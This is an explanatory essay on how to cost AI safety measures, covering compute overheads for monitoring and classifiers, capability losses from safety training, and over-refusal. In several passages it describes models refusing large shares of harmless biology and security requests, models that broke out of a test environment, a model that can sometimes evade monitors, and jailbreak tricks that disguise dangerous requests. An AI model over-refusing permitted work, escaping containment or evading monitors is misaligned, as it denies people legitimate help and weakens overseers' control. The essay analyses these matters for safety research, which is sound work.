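# Whose costs count when estimating the price of AI safety measures

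## What does it mean to put a price on an AI safety measure?

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new system for monitoring AI models uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It also mentioned substantial engineering work and delays to its research. All of these costs fall on OpenAI. The company expanded its monitoring after a security incident involving Hugging Face, another AI company. The 20% figure doesn't include what a second incident might cost Hugging Face or what customers lose if a model reaches them later.

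A safety measure is anything people do to make an AI system less likely to cause harm, such as monitoring it, training it to refuse dangerous requests, testing it, delaying its release or imposing a legal duty. Any figure for the cost of such a measure depends on an accounting boundary, which is the choice of whose gains and losses to count, which kinds, and over what period. OpenAI's figure has a narrow boundary, which suits a company planning how to use its chips but makes the figure a poor guide to what monitoring costs everybody.

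### Where the idea of an alignment tax came from

AI researchers usually call the price of a safety measure an alignment tax, or safety tax. It is the extra money, computing or time that a safer system needs, or the performance it loses, compared with a less safe one. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. The earliest use in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* is from a talk that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave in August 2019. Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI.

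In February 2017, Yudkowsky argued that aligning an advanced AI adds significant development time, in an essay now on the reading list of the EA Forum's *alignment tax* page. He compared two projects with the same ideas and computing resources, one careful and the other cutting every corner. He expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less. He supported this mostly with analogies to space probes, hospital equipment and secure operating systems, rather than with measurements.

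Christiano's version was about a gap between two things a person might want from an AI: that it robustly tries to do what the person wants, and that it is competent. He described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The "I" limits the tax to costs borne by the person who chooses the system. Christiano posted the talk's main diagram online in *AI alignment landscape* (2019). The researcher Rohin Shah commented there that the diagram showed a tax for alignment but not for the separate branch on coping with AI's effects on the world. Shah thought this was for lack of space, and expected that branch to need extra work too.

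Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, measured the tax directly. To test the worry that aligned models may perform worse than raw ones, they gave models the same tests with and without a simple safety measure, a prompt containing about 4,600 words of invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of Python programming, smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did noticeably better. On Lambada, a language test, the prompt lowered scores slightly, by about as much in large models as in small ones, though changes in formatting moved the scores far more. Askell and colleagues concluded that this particular measure imposes little tax on large models, but warned that stronger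 measures might still impose one.

Test scores don't measure all of the costs, even to the developer. A long prompt takes up some of the limited space for text that a model can read at once, and it uses computing power and memory every time the model runs. Askell and colleagues partly avoided this by training the prompt's effect into the model itself, although human raters preferred the version with the full prompt about 53% of the time. A prompt can therefore improve a model's coding score and still make the model more expensive to run.

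*Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, defines the term more broadly, counting developer time and computing as well as lost performance. It describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so developers have no reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all the system's usefulness. The concept is interesting mainly for what developers will do between those extremes. Christiano distinguished two responses, persuading developers and governments to pay the tax and doing research that lowers it.

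The word "tax" is a little misleading. An ordinary tax transfers money to a government, which can spend it on something else, but when a company uses computing time for monitoring, no one else can use that time.

### Jan Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, described three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post circulating by January 2023. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the model. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to make a raw trained model aligned enough to release.

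Leike roughly estimated the last two for InstructGPT, a version of the GPT-3 language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. He guessed that developing it cost about 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost. The process took about nine months the first time, but by the time of the post, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three months by reusing data and code.

Leike suggested a common unit for the performance tax. If an aligned model needs T% more computing when it is used to match the unaligned model on a task, the tax on that task is T%. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. How much a tax matters depends on the cost it applies to. In one of Leike's examples, AI systems do alignment research that would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before any tax. A tax of 1,000% would raise that cost to only 11% of the budget.

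The tax can also be negative. Leike reported that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to raw models of similar size, because raw models are not trained to help and are hard to steer. That comparison left out content restrictions, which may block legitimate uses. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) later discussed negative taxes at more length.

Leike defined all three taxes from the developer's side. Customers appear in the post as demand that the developer might lose. A weaker model is worth less to them, they may switch to a competitor's, and each day of delay loses the developer what they would have paid. Leike wanted to explain why companies might not adopt alignment techniques, and thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. The developer's view is right for that purpose, but it leaves out the value customers get from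 a model beyond its price, and the people an unaligned model would harm.

### The economic terms

Economists have names for the missing items. They come from cost-benefit analysis, the practice of adding up a decision's gains and losses in money.

Private cost is what a measure costs the firm that carries it out, such as the chips and engineers that OpenAI assigns to monitoring. Social cost is what the measure costs everyone combined, not counting payments that only move money between people. If a company trains a chatbot to refuse questions about drugs, the social cost includes the trouble this causes a nurse who asks about a safe dose and gets no answer.

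An externality is a gain or loss that the price does not reflect, and that affects someone who had no part in the decision. For example, someone who loses their savings to a scammer using a cloned voice may never have bought anything from the company whose model produced the voice.

A transfer is a loss to one party that is an equal gain to another, so it is not a cost to society as a whole. If a company restricts its image generator and loses a customer to a less restricted competitor, the profit that moves with the customer is a transfer. Something like this may have happened to OpenAI's DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use. Leike gives this example but notes that the products differed in several other ways.

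Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of the resources a measure uses. Chips that run a monitor cannot train a new model at the same time, so the monitor's cost is the value of that training, regardless of what the company paid for the chips.

The baseline is what would happen without the measure, and it is easy to get wrong. Leike considers a model that must write four answers on 10% of its tasks, and puts the tax at 40%. But the model would have written one answer to each of those tasks anyway, so only three are extra and the tax is 30%.

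In cost-benefit analysis, people have standing if the analysis counts their gains and losses. Whittington and MacRae argued in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis* (1986) that analysts had paid too little attention to standing, and listed criminals and foreigners among the difficult cases. When an AI model refuses to write a fraudulent email, the would-be fraudster loses something. Few people would count that loss as a cost, but leaving it out is still a decision about standing. Dobes says in *A cross-border perspective on 'standing' in cost-benefit analysis* that analysts often skip the question of who has standing.

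A firm that counts only its own money is doing what economists call a financial appraisal. *Standing and Perspective in CBA*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes this from a social analysis. Leike's three forms of the alignment tax belong with financial appraisal.

### Three questions and an invented safeguard

People arguing about the price of safety often merge three questions: what a measure costs, who bears the cost, and whether the measure is worth it. Estimating the gross cost, which is the cost before subtracting any benefits, answers only the first. Monitoring that takes 20% more computing could be worthwhile or wasteful, depending on what it prevents.

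In a hypothetical case, a developer adds a safeguard to its model that costs it $10 million. Users lose $4 million in value because the model now refuses some harmless requests. A rival earns $3 million more in profit from customers who switch. The safeguard also reduces expected losses by $12 million for outsiders, who deal with neither company. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so the $12 million could come from cutting the chance of a $200 million accident from 10% to 4%.

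In this example, the developer's $10 million cost consists of $7 million spent on computing and staff and $3 million of profit lost to the rival. The rival's $3 million gain is that same lost profit. The users' $4 million loss already accounts for the benefit that those who switch get from the rival's product.

| In $ million | Developer alone | Developer and users | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's computing and staff | −7 | −7 | −7 |
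| Developer's profit lost to the rival | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Users' lost use | not counted | −4 | −4 |
| Rival's extra profit | not counted | not counted | +3 |
| Outsiders' avoided losses | not counted | not counted | +12 |
| Result | −10 | −14 | +1 |

In the last column, the rival's gain cancels the developer's lost profit. Society gives up $11 million, consisting of $7 million of computing and staff time and $4 million of use, and avoids $12 million in expected losses. An analyst who counted the developer's full $10 million but left out the rival's gain would compare $14 million in costs with $12 million in avoided losses, and would reject a safeguard that leaves society $1 million better off.

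The assumption about the $3 million changes the result. If the developer had spent $10 million on computing and staff and lost another $3 million in profit, it would have lost $13 million in total. The result for society would be −13 − 4 + 3 + 12, or −$2 million, and the safeguard would not be worth having. Anyone who publishes a developer's cost therefore needs to say whether it includes sales lost to competitors.

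Widening the boundary can make the safeguard look better or worse. Counting users as well as the developer makes it look $4 million worse, while adding outsiders makes it look much better. The safeguard can still be a net loss under the widest boundary. If it avoided $8 million in losses instead of $12 million, society would end up $3 million worse off.

Who bears the cost can change while the total stays the same. Suppose the developer raises its prices and recovers $5 million from users, who keep using the model as much as before. The developer's loss falls to $5 million, the users' loss rises to $9 million, and society's net gain is still $1 million.

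Or suppose the law requires the developer to compensate outsiders in full for any accident. The safeguard then saves the developer $12 million in expected payments, which turns its loss of $10 million into a gain of $2 million. Outsiders neither gain nor lose from the safeguard, since they would be compensated either way, and the total is again +$1 million. But the developer now has its own reason to adopt the safeguard. For much the same reason, the economist Arthur Pigou proposed a tax on harmful activities equal to the damage they do to others.

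Whether the safeguard is worth paying for also depends on the alternatives. A simpler safeguard that cost society $5 million and spared outsiders $11 million would leave society $6 million better off, and would be the better choice if the developer could adopt only one. A developer can find its spending on computing and staff in its own accounts, but the outsiders' $12 million rests on an estimate of how likely an accident is and how much the safeguard reduces that likelihood. This estimate is especially hard to make for very large but unlikely losses. If the true saving is below $11 million, the original safeguard costs society more than it is worth.

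## What do published figures for computing overhead include?

Developers can measure computing more directly than any other part of a safety measure's cost, but published figures for it range from about 1% to about 24%. These figures cover different safeguards and are percentages of different totals.

### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI says the monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a trained model. The company added that this overhead varies substantially across training and evaluation workloads, but gave no range.

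OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, if the model is at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. In August 2026, OpenAI extended the requirement to every use of Astra, a stronger model it had not yet released, whenever Astra has tools. The requirement does not cover weaker models, work without tools, or pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

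The monitoring starts with detectors that use little computing and check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use much more computing. The computing overhead therefore depends on how often the detectors raise an alarm, which is probably one reason it varies so much.

The 20% covers only computing. It leaves out the staff who receive the most serious alerts and have 30 minutes to clear them, the engineers who isolated risky workloads from the internet, and OpenAI's pause in training. Not all of the 20% is new spending, because OpenAI was already monitoring its internal coding agents and its largest reinforcement learning runs before the August expansion.

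The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total computing it monitors (*OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, 2026), so nobody outside the company can convert the 20% into dollars.

The monitored share has also grown since then. When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, it began monitoring all of its customers' use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" for this monitoring but gives no percentage. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company based the new system on its internal one, so 20% may be a reasonable first guess. But customers' tasks could set off more or fewer alarms than research does.

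### Barclays' $44 billion

In September 2026, Barclays analysts led by Ross Sandler estimated what a 20% overhead would cost the whole AI industry. Zhao Ying (赵颖) set out their calculation in *“AI安全”的市场意义* ("The market significance of 'AI safety'").

Barclays forecast that the industry would spend $246 billion on computing in 2027, $132 billion on training and $114 billion on inference. It assumed that AI companies would monitor all of the inference and the $104 billion of training that follows pre-training. These total about $219 billion, allowing for rounding. At 20% of that amount, monitoring would cost about $44 billion, or 18% of the $246 billion. For 2028, Barclays expected monitoring to cost $76 billion, again about 18% of total computing spending.

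The arithmetic is right, but it covers much more than OpenAI's statement did. OpenAI was describing its own rules, and Barclays applied them to every AI company. OpenAI monitors reinforcement learning that involves tools, while Barclays included all training after pre-training. For inference outside training and evaluations, OpenAI's rule covered only Astra with tools, but Barclays included every answer from every chatbot. Zhao says OpenAI's requirement covers all inference by models at Sol's level or above, but OpenAI didn't write that.

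Barclays expected almost all models in 2027 to be more capable than Sol. That is plausible, but a capable model can still answer a question without using tools. Applying the 20% to all $104 billion of training is also a problem, because OpenAI's figure is a share of inference computing. Reinforcement learning uses computing for inference, when the model attempts tasks, but also for adjusting the model afterwards.

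The $44 billion result depends heavily on assumptions about scope. If companies monitored half of the later training and half of the inference, the monitored computing would be $109 billion. At a 20% overhead rate, monitoring it would cost about $22 billion, or 9% of the total. If the rate also fell to 10%, the cost would be about $11 billion, or 4%. The monitored shares are invented for illustration.

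At a 20% rate, $44 billion is close to the maximum for 2027, because Barclays assumed that companies would monitor 89% of their computing. Monitoring all of it would cost $49 billion. OpenAI's decision to monitor customers' use of Astra moved its practice closer to this assumption. The $44 billion excludes staff costs, such as those for outside auditors who work inside AI companies, though Barclays thought these were still minor.

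### How Anthropic's overhead fell

Barclays kept the rate at 20% for both years, but such rates can change quickly. One did for Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. These classifiers are AI models that read conversations with Claude and block help with making weapons such as nerve agents. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

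*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the first version of its classifiers would add 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). That version used two classifiers, one for users' messages and one for Claude's answers, both built from a smaller Claude model. The researchers applied estimated costs per token to a random sample of conversations from Anthropic's chatbot, and assumed that engineers would implement the classifiers efficiently. The figure is therefore a projection of running costs for classifiers that dealt only with chemical weapons. It doesn't count the harmless requests that the classifiers block.

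The overhead figure doesn't count the cost of development. Anthropic invited outsiders to try to break an earlier prototype, and they spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, though Sharma and colleagues warned that this may be too high. Anthropic paid them $95,000 in total, or about $20 an hour. If some participants' time was worth more than they received, they bore part of the cost of the safeguard.

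A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) listed a "relative compute overhead" of 3.5% for a new version. This means 3.5% of the compute used by the previous classifiers, not 3.5% of the compute used to run Claude. If the previous classifiers added 23.7% to the compute used to run Claude, the new ones would add about 0.8%.

That roughly agrees with Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, which gives an overhead of about 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The figures can't match exactly because the older system in the 2026 comparison used a different classifier for answers and protected a different model than the system in the 2025 estimate did. Opus is also larger and more expensive than Sonnet, so the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to its cost.

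Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the old pair of classifiers with a single classifier that reads each answer together with the question. They did this because attackers had learned to disguise Claude's answers, for example by having it call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The new classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair, because a larger model now had to check the answers.

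They then put a smaller classifier, which uses about a third of the compute, in front of the larger one and sent only about 10% of traffic on to the larger one. This takes 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. Newer models and better software saved more, and total compute fell by a factor of 5.4.

Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that uses numbers Claude already computes while writing its answer. In one of their examples, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the computing overhead fell by another factor of eight.

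Protection appears to have improved as the overhead fell. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old one, although a rate based on a single vulnerability is uncertain. The new version also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Anyone who still used the 23.7% figure in 2026 would have overstated this safeguard's computing overhead by a factor of more than 20.

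OpenAI's 20% may not fall as far. Its system already starts with detectors that need little compute and read the model's internal activity, the kind of change that saved Anthropic the most compute. Its investigators also have a harder job, since they examine long sequences of actions for signs of theft or sabotage.

Monitoring can also become more expensive as models change. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper on how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning, found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. A developer could therefore make monitoring easier without losing ability by using a smaller model that reasons for longer, but inference would cost more in total. The 20% would exclude that extra cost, which would be counted as part of running the model. The extra cost may become relevant because OpenAI reported that Astra is harder to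 monitor than Sol and can sometimes evade monitors when researchers ask it to.

### The denominator problem

A safeguard can add a lot of computing to the workloads it covers but little to a company's total. If monitoring adds 20% to workloads that make up 10% of a company's computing, the total rises by 2%. If they make up half, the total rises by 10%. The overall overhead is the rate for monitored workloads multiplied by their share of the company's computing, and OpenAI published only the rate.

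The same safeguard can add a larger or smaller percentage to total computing costs, depending on how much of the total is inference. The research group Epoch AI reports that in 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research. A safeguard that added 20% to the cost of all inference would have cost $360 million, or about 6% of the total. Barclays forecasts that inference will make up 46% of the industry's computing in 2027, in which case the same safeguard would add about 9%.

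| Figure | Percentage of what | What the safeguard covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: about 20% | Inference computing that OpenAI monitors | Training and evaluations with tools at Sol's level or above, and Astra with tools |
| Barclays, via Zhao: 18% | All of the industry's computing in 2027 | All inference and all training after pre-training |
| Sharma and colleagues: 23.7% | Cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Chemical weapons |
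| Cunningham and colleagues: 3.5% | Cost of the previous classifiers | Chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Anthropic: about 1% | Cost of running Claude Opus 4 | The same as the 3.5% figure |

Overhead figures are easy to misstate. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* describes OpenAI's overhead as "dedicating a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" to monitoring. That share would be too high even if OpenAI monitored everything on the cluster. For every 100 chips doing the original work, another 20 would run the monitor, so monitoring would use 20 of the 120 chips, or 17%.

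Companies can also influence a percentage by choosing the denominator. A company can divide a safeguard's cost by its whole budget to make the safeguard look cheap, or by the cost of a single workload to make its spending look generous. A cost-benefit analysis needs the amount in dollars.

### Saving expensive safeguards for the riskiest tasks

Competition may keep companies from adopting expensive safeguards, as Leike feared. One answer is that a company doesn't have to apply a safeguard to everything.

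Suppose a company's AI agents carry out a million tasks at a cost of $1 each. A thorough safeguard, perhaps several independent models checking every step, adds $100 per task. Applying it to every task would cost $100 million, which no company would pay to protect $1 million of work. But if only 1,000 of the tasks could cause a disaster, protecting those would cost $100,000 and raise the total by 10%.

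But the company has to know in advance which 1,000 tasks those are. Suppose its screening system catches 90% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 900 dangerous tasks and 9,990 harmless ones, and the safeguard now costs about $1.09 million, more than the work itself. The company spends about 92% of that money on harmless tasks, while 100 dangerous ones get no extra protection. Less sensitive screening could save money, but it would usually miss more of the dangerous tasks.

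Anthropic's classifiers avoid this problem because their second stage is fairly cheap to run. If checking the 5.5% of traffic that the probe passed on had cost $100 for every $1 of work, the overhead would have been 550%.

Attackers can also make dangerous tasks look harmless. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that scatter fragments of a forbidden question through computer code and ask the model to put the question back together. Screening that works on ordinary traffic may fail against someone trying to get past it.

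OpenAI's experience shows that companies can misjudge where the risk is. Before the Hugging Face incident, it concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. But according to The Next Web, the incident began when OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills and they broke out of their isolated test environment. OpenAI has since required monitoring for all evaluations with tools at Sol's level or above.

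Selective use is more promising when a company can decide where the risky steps happen. For example, it could give the password to its customer database to only one closely monitored agent and make all other agents send their requests to that agent. The company then relies less on predicting which tasks are dangerous, but it still has to find every route to the database.

### Who finally pays for the computing

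An OpenAI spokesperson told the technology site The Register in August that the monitoring was an internal research cost and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers, The Next Web reported. Two weeks later, OpenAI started monitoring customers' use of Astra. That is not internal research, so the spokesperson's reason doesn't cover that part of the cost.

Customers can also bear the cost without seeing a charge on their bill, if a company cuts its prices more slowly than it otherwise would or sets lower limits on use. If it does neither, its investors bear the cost through lower profits or larger losses. OpenAI does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030, so for now the money comes largely from investors, who will hope to recover it from customers later.

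Barclays expected AI companies' gross margins on inference (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) to fall towards 65% in the long run as safety costs build up. Some companies' margins were above 80%. Barclays thought the effect on profits would depend on whether companies could raise their prices.

Most of the fall in margin that Barclays predicted would have to come from price competition or from costs other than monitoring. A company with $100 of revenue and $20 of computing costs has a margin of 80%. If monitoring adds 20% to those costs, they rise to $24 and the margin falls to 76%. For the margin to reach 65%, computing costs would have to rise by 75%, to $35, or the company would have to spend $24 and cut its prices by about 31%.

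If the company in the same example adds the $4 to its prices, customers pay for all of the monitoring, but the margin is still only 77%. To get back to 80%, the company would have to charge $120, so customers would pay $20 more for $4 of monitoring, though competition would normally prevent that.

Some companies start with margins below 80%. Muppidi's *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* reported that OpenAI's margin after the computing costs of serving paying users was about 70% in October 2025, up from about 52% at the end of 2024. At 70%, a 20% rise in those costs would reduce the margin to 64%.

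Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* looks at all of OpenAI's products together and gives a much thinner margin. It estimates revenue of $6 billion and inference costs of $4 billion from August to December 2025. Monitoring all of that inference at 20% of its cost would have added $800 million and reduced the remaining $2 billion by 40%. OpenAI monitors only part of its inference, so the real effect would be smaller. The same monitoring would still take a much larger share of this margin than of the one Barclays used.

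The $44 billion in Barclays' forecast differs from the cost to society. Part of it would be extra profit for the cloud companies and chipmakers that supply the computing, which is a transfer to them rather than a cost to society. But if chips are scarce, the opportunity cost of using them for monitoring may be higher than what the AI companies paid for them. The price of computing may also leave out some of the harm from generating the electricity.

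## Who pays when a safeguard makes a model refuse or perform worse?

A safeguard can also make a model less useful by reducing its capability or causing it to refuse harmless requests. Users bear most of that loss, and it rarely appears in anyone's accounts.

### How researchers measure a capability penalty

Researchers give the same model the same tests before and after safety training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the safety tax on reasoning as

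tax = max(0, average score before − average score after)

A model that drops from 60% to 55% has a tax of 5 points, and a model that improves has a tax of zero.

The early performance penalties were small, as Askell and colleagues found in 2021 when they tested a safety prompt on large models. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, which scored somewhat lower after its new training on standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text into the new training.

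Much larger penalties appeared in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an openly available reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. They tried two sets of examples. Each DirectRefusal example contains a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while SafeChain examples contain long reasoning. They then tested the model on competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

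SafeChain lowered the model's score by 7 points, and DirectRefusal lowered it by 31, to 32.5%. That was below the 40.8% the underlying model scored before it was trained to reason. The DirectRefusal training took only ten minutes on eight chips, so a company that counted only its computing would have recorded almost no cost for a safeguard that roughly halved the model's score.

The drop in performance also varied between models. DeepSeek32B lost only one point on the science test with SafeChain, or two questions out of 198, but it still gave harmful answers to 42% of dangerous questions, down from 51%. LIMO32B lost eight points with SafeChain and became no safer.

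In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that much of the damage came from training a model on text that other models had written. They had a smaller model, s1.1-7B, rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training it on them. With DirectRefusal, this reduced the loss from 39 points to 9. With STAR-1, another set of examples, the loss fell only from 17 points to 14.

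| Model and safety training | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: s1.1-32B, none | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Xie and colleagues: s1.1-7B, none | 57.8% | 55.1% |
| with DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 1.2% |
| with DirectRefusal, reworded | 48.7% | 1.9% |

By November 2026, Sun and colleagues could train models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters for safety without lowering their scores on general reasoning tests. At each training step, their method calculates one change to the model that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning. The mathematical guarantee that this protects reasoning is approximate and holds for small steps. It also covers only the kinds of task used in training,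 such as mathematics and programming, so a skill that nobody tests could still get worse.

These experiments used openly available models and fairly simple training. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* compares two versions of a leading commercial model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is only for vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. When Fable's safeguards triggered, a weaker Claude model usually finished the task, which probably explains much of the gap. On OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, Anthropic instead gave Fable a zero on tasks where its safeguards triggered. The measured penalty therefore depends partly on how the tester scores a blocked task.

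### Turning a lower score into a cost

The cost to users is the number of real tasks they lose, multiplied by what each task is worth to them, minus the value they recover by other means. An analyst has to estimate these amounts because a five-point drop on a benchmark is not in itself a cost to anyone.

Suppose a company's programmers give a model a million tasks a year, and a safeguard lowers its score on a programming benchmark from 60% to 55%. If each completed task is worth $30 to the company beyond what it pays for the model, a naive estimate of its annual loss is 5% of a million tasks times $30, or $1.5 million.

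But benchmarks are usually harder than everyday work. Suppose only 200,000 of the tasks are as hard as the benchmark, and the safeguard doesn't affect the model's performance on the rest. The programmers then lose 10,000 tasks, worth $300,000. They still finish 7,000 of them by trying again, using another model or writing the code themselves, at an extra cost of $10 per task. This recovers $20 per task, or $140,000 in total. The loss is therefore $160,000, about a ninth of the first estimate.

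The true cost could also be higher. If the programmers miss 500 of the remaining 3,000 failures, and each later causes $400 of damage, the loss rises to $360,000. The benchmark provides only the five points. The other numbers depend on who uses the model and what they do when it fails, and benchmark studies don't collect them.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

When a model wrongly refuses a request, the user loses the answer, or the time it takes to get one elsewhere. This is rare in ordinary use. The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues described in 2025 refused an extra 0.38% of Anthropic's normal traffic, and the 2026 version refused 0.05%.

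Researchers find much higher refusal rates when they test models on harmless requests chosen to look dangerous. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) covers six recent models, which refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the requests in XSTest, an older set, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder one. These rates are useful for comparing models, but they greatly overstate how often models refuse ordinary users.

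The measured refusal rate also depends on which part of the system researchers test. On another difficult set, OR-Bench-Hard, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. Anyone who tested the model without the classifier would have missed about three quarters of the refusals.

### Biologists and security defenders

Models refuse people who work on dangerous subjects for good reasons far more often than other users. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each. The harmless version was about an ordinary human protein, and the most sensitive about a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen. In May 2026 they gave every request to 19 models five times.

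Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the harmless requests, GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 91.5%. Thirteen of the 19 models refused less than 7%, but some of those thirteen refuse almost nothing. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that any safe model should refuse, and Mistral Large 3 refused in only one of 75 attempts. Grok 4.20 refused in all 75 but refused only 3% of the harmless requests, so a developer can block the clearest dangers without blocking most legitimate work.

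Anthropic's Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the harmless requests, and the later Opus 4.7 refused more than twice that share. Both refused every request in the most sensitive group. On this test, the stricter model refused biologists more often without making anyone safer. But the test didn't include attackers who disguise their requests, and Opus 4.7 may have been harder to fool.

A biologist can also lose more than one answer to a single refusal. Some laboratories now have a model run a series of protein-design programs, and a refusal at any step stops the series.

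Security defenders have a similar problem because they use the same words as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting as refusals any answers too vague to use. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and none of those about analysing logs.

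The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed that statement from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to have permission, so the models may have learned to associate the claim with attacks. The study came out in March 2026, but it used models from 2024, so the rates may be quite different now.

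### Sending requests to a weaker model

Users lose less from a wrong refusal if the developer gives them a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When its classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead and told the user. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

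A user whose request goes to Opus loses the difference in quality between the two models' answers. That difference may be nothing for a question about a blood test but large for a week of work on a new drug. Biologists bore a large part of this loss, because Anthropic rerouted most requests about biology and chemistry at launch.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related rerouting by about 85%. Patients, students and doctors gained the most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. A large drop in total rerouting can therefore do little for professional researchers and drug developers, who lose the most when requests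 are rerouted.

The size of the loss also depends on the baseline. Biologists lost access to a much better model if the baseline is Fable 5 without biology safeguards. But Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months. Biologists lost nothing relative to that delay, since they could still use Opus 4.8, and everyone else got Fable 5 sooner.

Anthropic later opened programs that give vetted biologists and security workers the looser safeguards of Mythos 5.1. These programs reduce the loss for the people most affected, but applicants must spend time proving who they are, and at first only some US organisations could take part. Fable 5 also placed a burden on business customers that no benchmark measures. Anthropic required them to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could look for attacks. After working with more than 100 customers, it then developed a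 system that lets businesses store the data themselves.

### What users recover elsewhere

When a model refuses, some users can get the answer from a competitor. The researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models how a soap-like chemical helps to remove human cells from medical samples, and reported the results in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on the blog bede.im. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that anyone can download, answered in under four minutes for 5 cents. The older Opus 5 also answered, for $2.15. Quick, an expert on the subject, gave DeepSeek's answer 85% and Opus 5's answer 75%.

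Because of the refusal on this question, the researchers spent a few cents and had to set up a second model. This example covers only one question and one grader, and a refusal in the middle of a long project would be harder to work around. An employer may also forbid staff to use other models.

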